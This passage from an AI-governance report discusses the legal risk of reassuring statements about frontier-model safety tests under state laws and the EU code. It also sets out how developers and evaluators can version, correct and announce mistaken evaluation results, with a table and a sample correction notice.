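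Reassuring statements carry the most legal risk. "The model gives novices no meaningful help" claims much more than the trial found. "Our testing did not show that the model crosses our threshold" is literally true, but it omits that the testing did not rule this out either. The state laws define neither "materially" nor "misleading", so a court would have to decide whether that sentence breaks the rule. The developer's own plan would probably count against it, because a reassurance is hard to call reasonable when the developer had already registered that such a result would be inconclusive.

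Unfortunately, a developer that never wrote down what its results would mean could defend the same sentence more easily. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring developers to publish the bounds for each test alongside the general thresholds in their frameworks. New York can clarify its requirements because the law gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

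### How to correct a published result

The three state laws do not expressly require developers to correct a release report that turns out to be wrong. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false registration details, such as its address, but has no equivalent rule for a mistaken test score. Repeating a claim after learning it is false would be hard to defend as good faith. It is less clear whether a developer breaks the law by leaving the old claim on its website.

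The EU code is more useful here because it requires each updated Model Report to have a date, a version number and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. Developers could do the same for their public reports, starting with the first version, so that readers can tell which claim a correction replaces.

The test needs a version number too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a numbering system that distinguishes a redesigned test from a minor addition or a bug fix. It also advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact code and settings. With these records, an evaluator who finds an error can work out which results it affected and decide whether to rerun that part.

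The correction should then state what changed, because this determines whether the old result is still usable.

| What changed | What happens to the old result | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It is still true of the old version | Publish the new result beside it, labelled as new and not as a correction |
| The test | It may no longer be comparable with other results | Rerun the affected part, including for the models in the comparison |
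| The grading | The answers are still valid, but the scores may not be | Regrade all the stored answers in the same way |
| The interpretation | The data and scores are still valid | Explain what changed the evaluators' minds, and whether anyone disagrees |

Fouchier's revised H5N1 paper, which contained no new data, is an example of a changed interpretation.

The old version should stay online with a prominent link to the new one. If the old version contains hazardous details, the developer can remove them and explain the removal in general terms, as the state laws require for redactions. The developer should also contact the people who relied on the result, including regulators, outside reviewers and companies that use the model, because someone who has already copied the score into a safety assessment will not see a note on a website. If the error could affect a decision about safeguards,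 the developer should tell them before it finishes rerunning the test.

OpenAI's correction of GPT-6 Astra's World-Class Biology score, described earlier, shows why a correction should include its reason. The old figure, the new one and the reason (only Astra had web access) are all public, which is much more open than silently replacing the number. Without the reason, a reader might have thought that the model had become less capable. The correction widened Astra's deficit against GPT-5.6 Sol from about six points to nine.

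The correction also made Astra look slightly less dangerous, so it put no pressure on OpenAI to add safeguards. Openness is harder when a correction removes a reassurance that the developer has already given. For an invented trial that had appeared to rule out a gain of 15 points, the notice could read:

"Version 1.1 (12 February 2027) corrects version 1.0, which reported a gain of 4 points (95% interval −4 to 12) and said that this ruled out meaningful help. The correct gain is 9 points (1 to 17), so the trial is inconclusive. Our grading software had skipped the last page of some plans. The model and the plans are unchanged. We have added the stronger safeguards and informed the EU's AI Office, our outside reviewers and the companies that use the model. Version 1.0 is still online, with a link to this notice."
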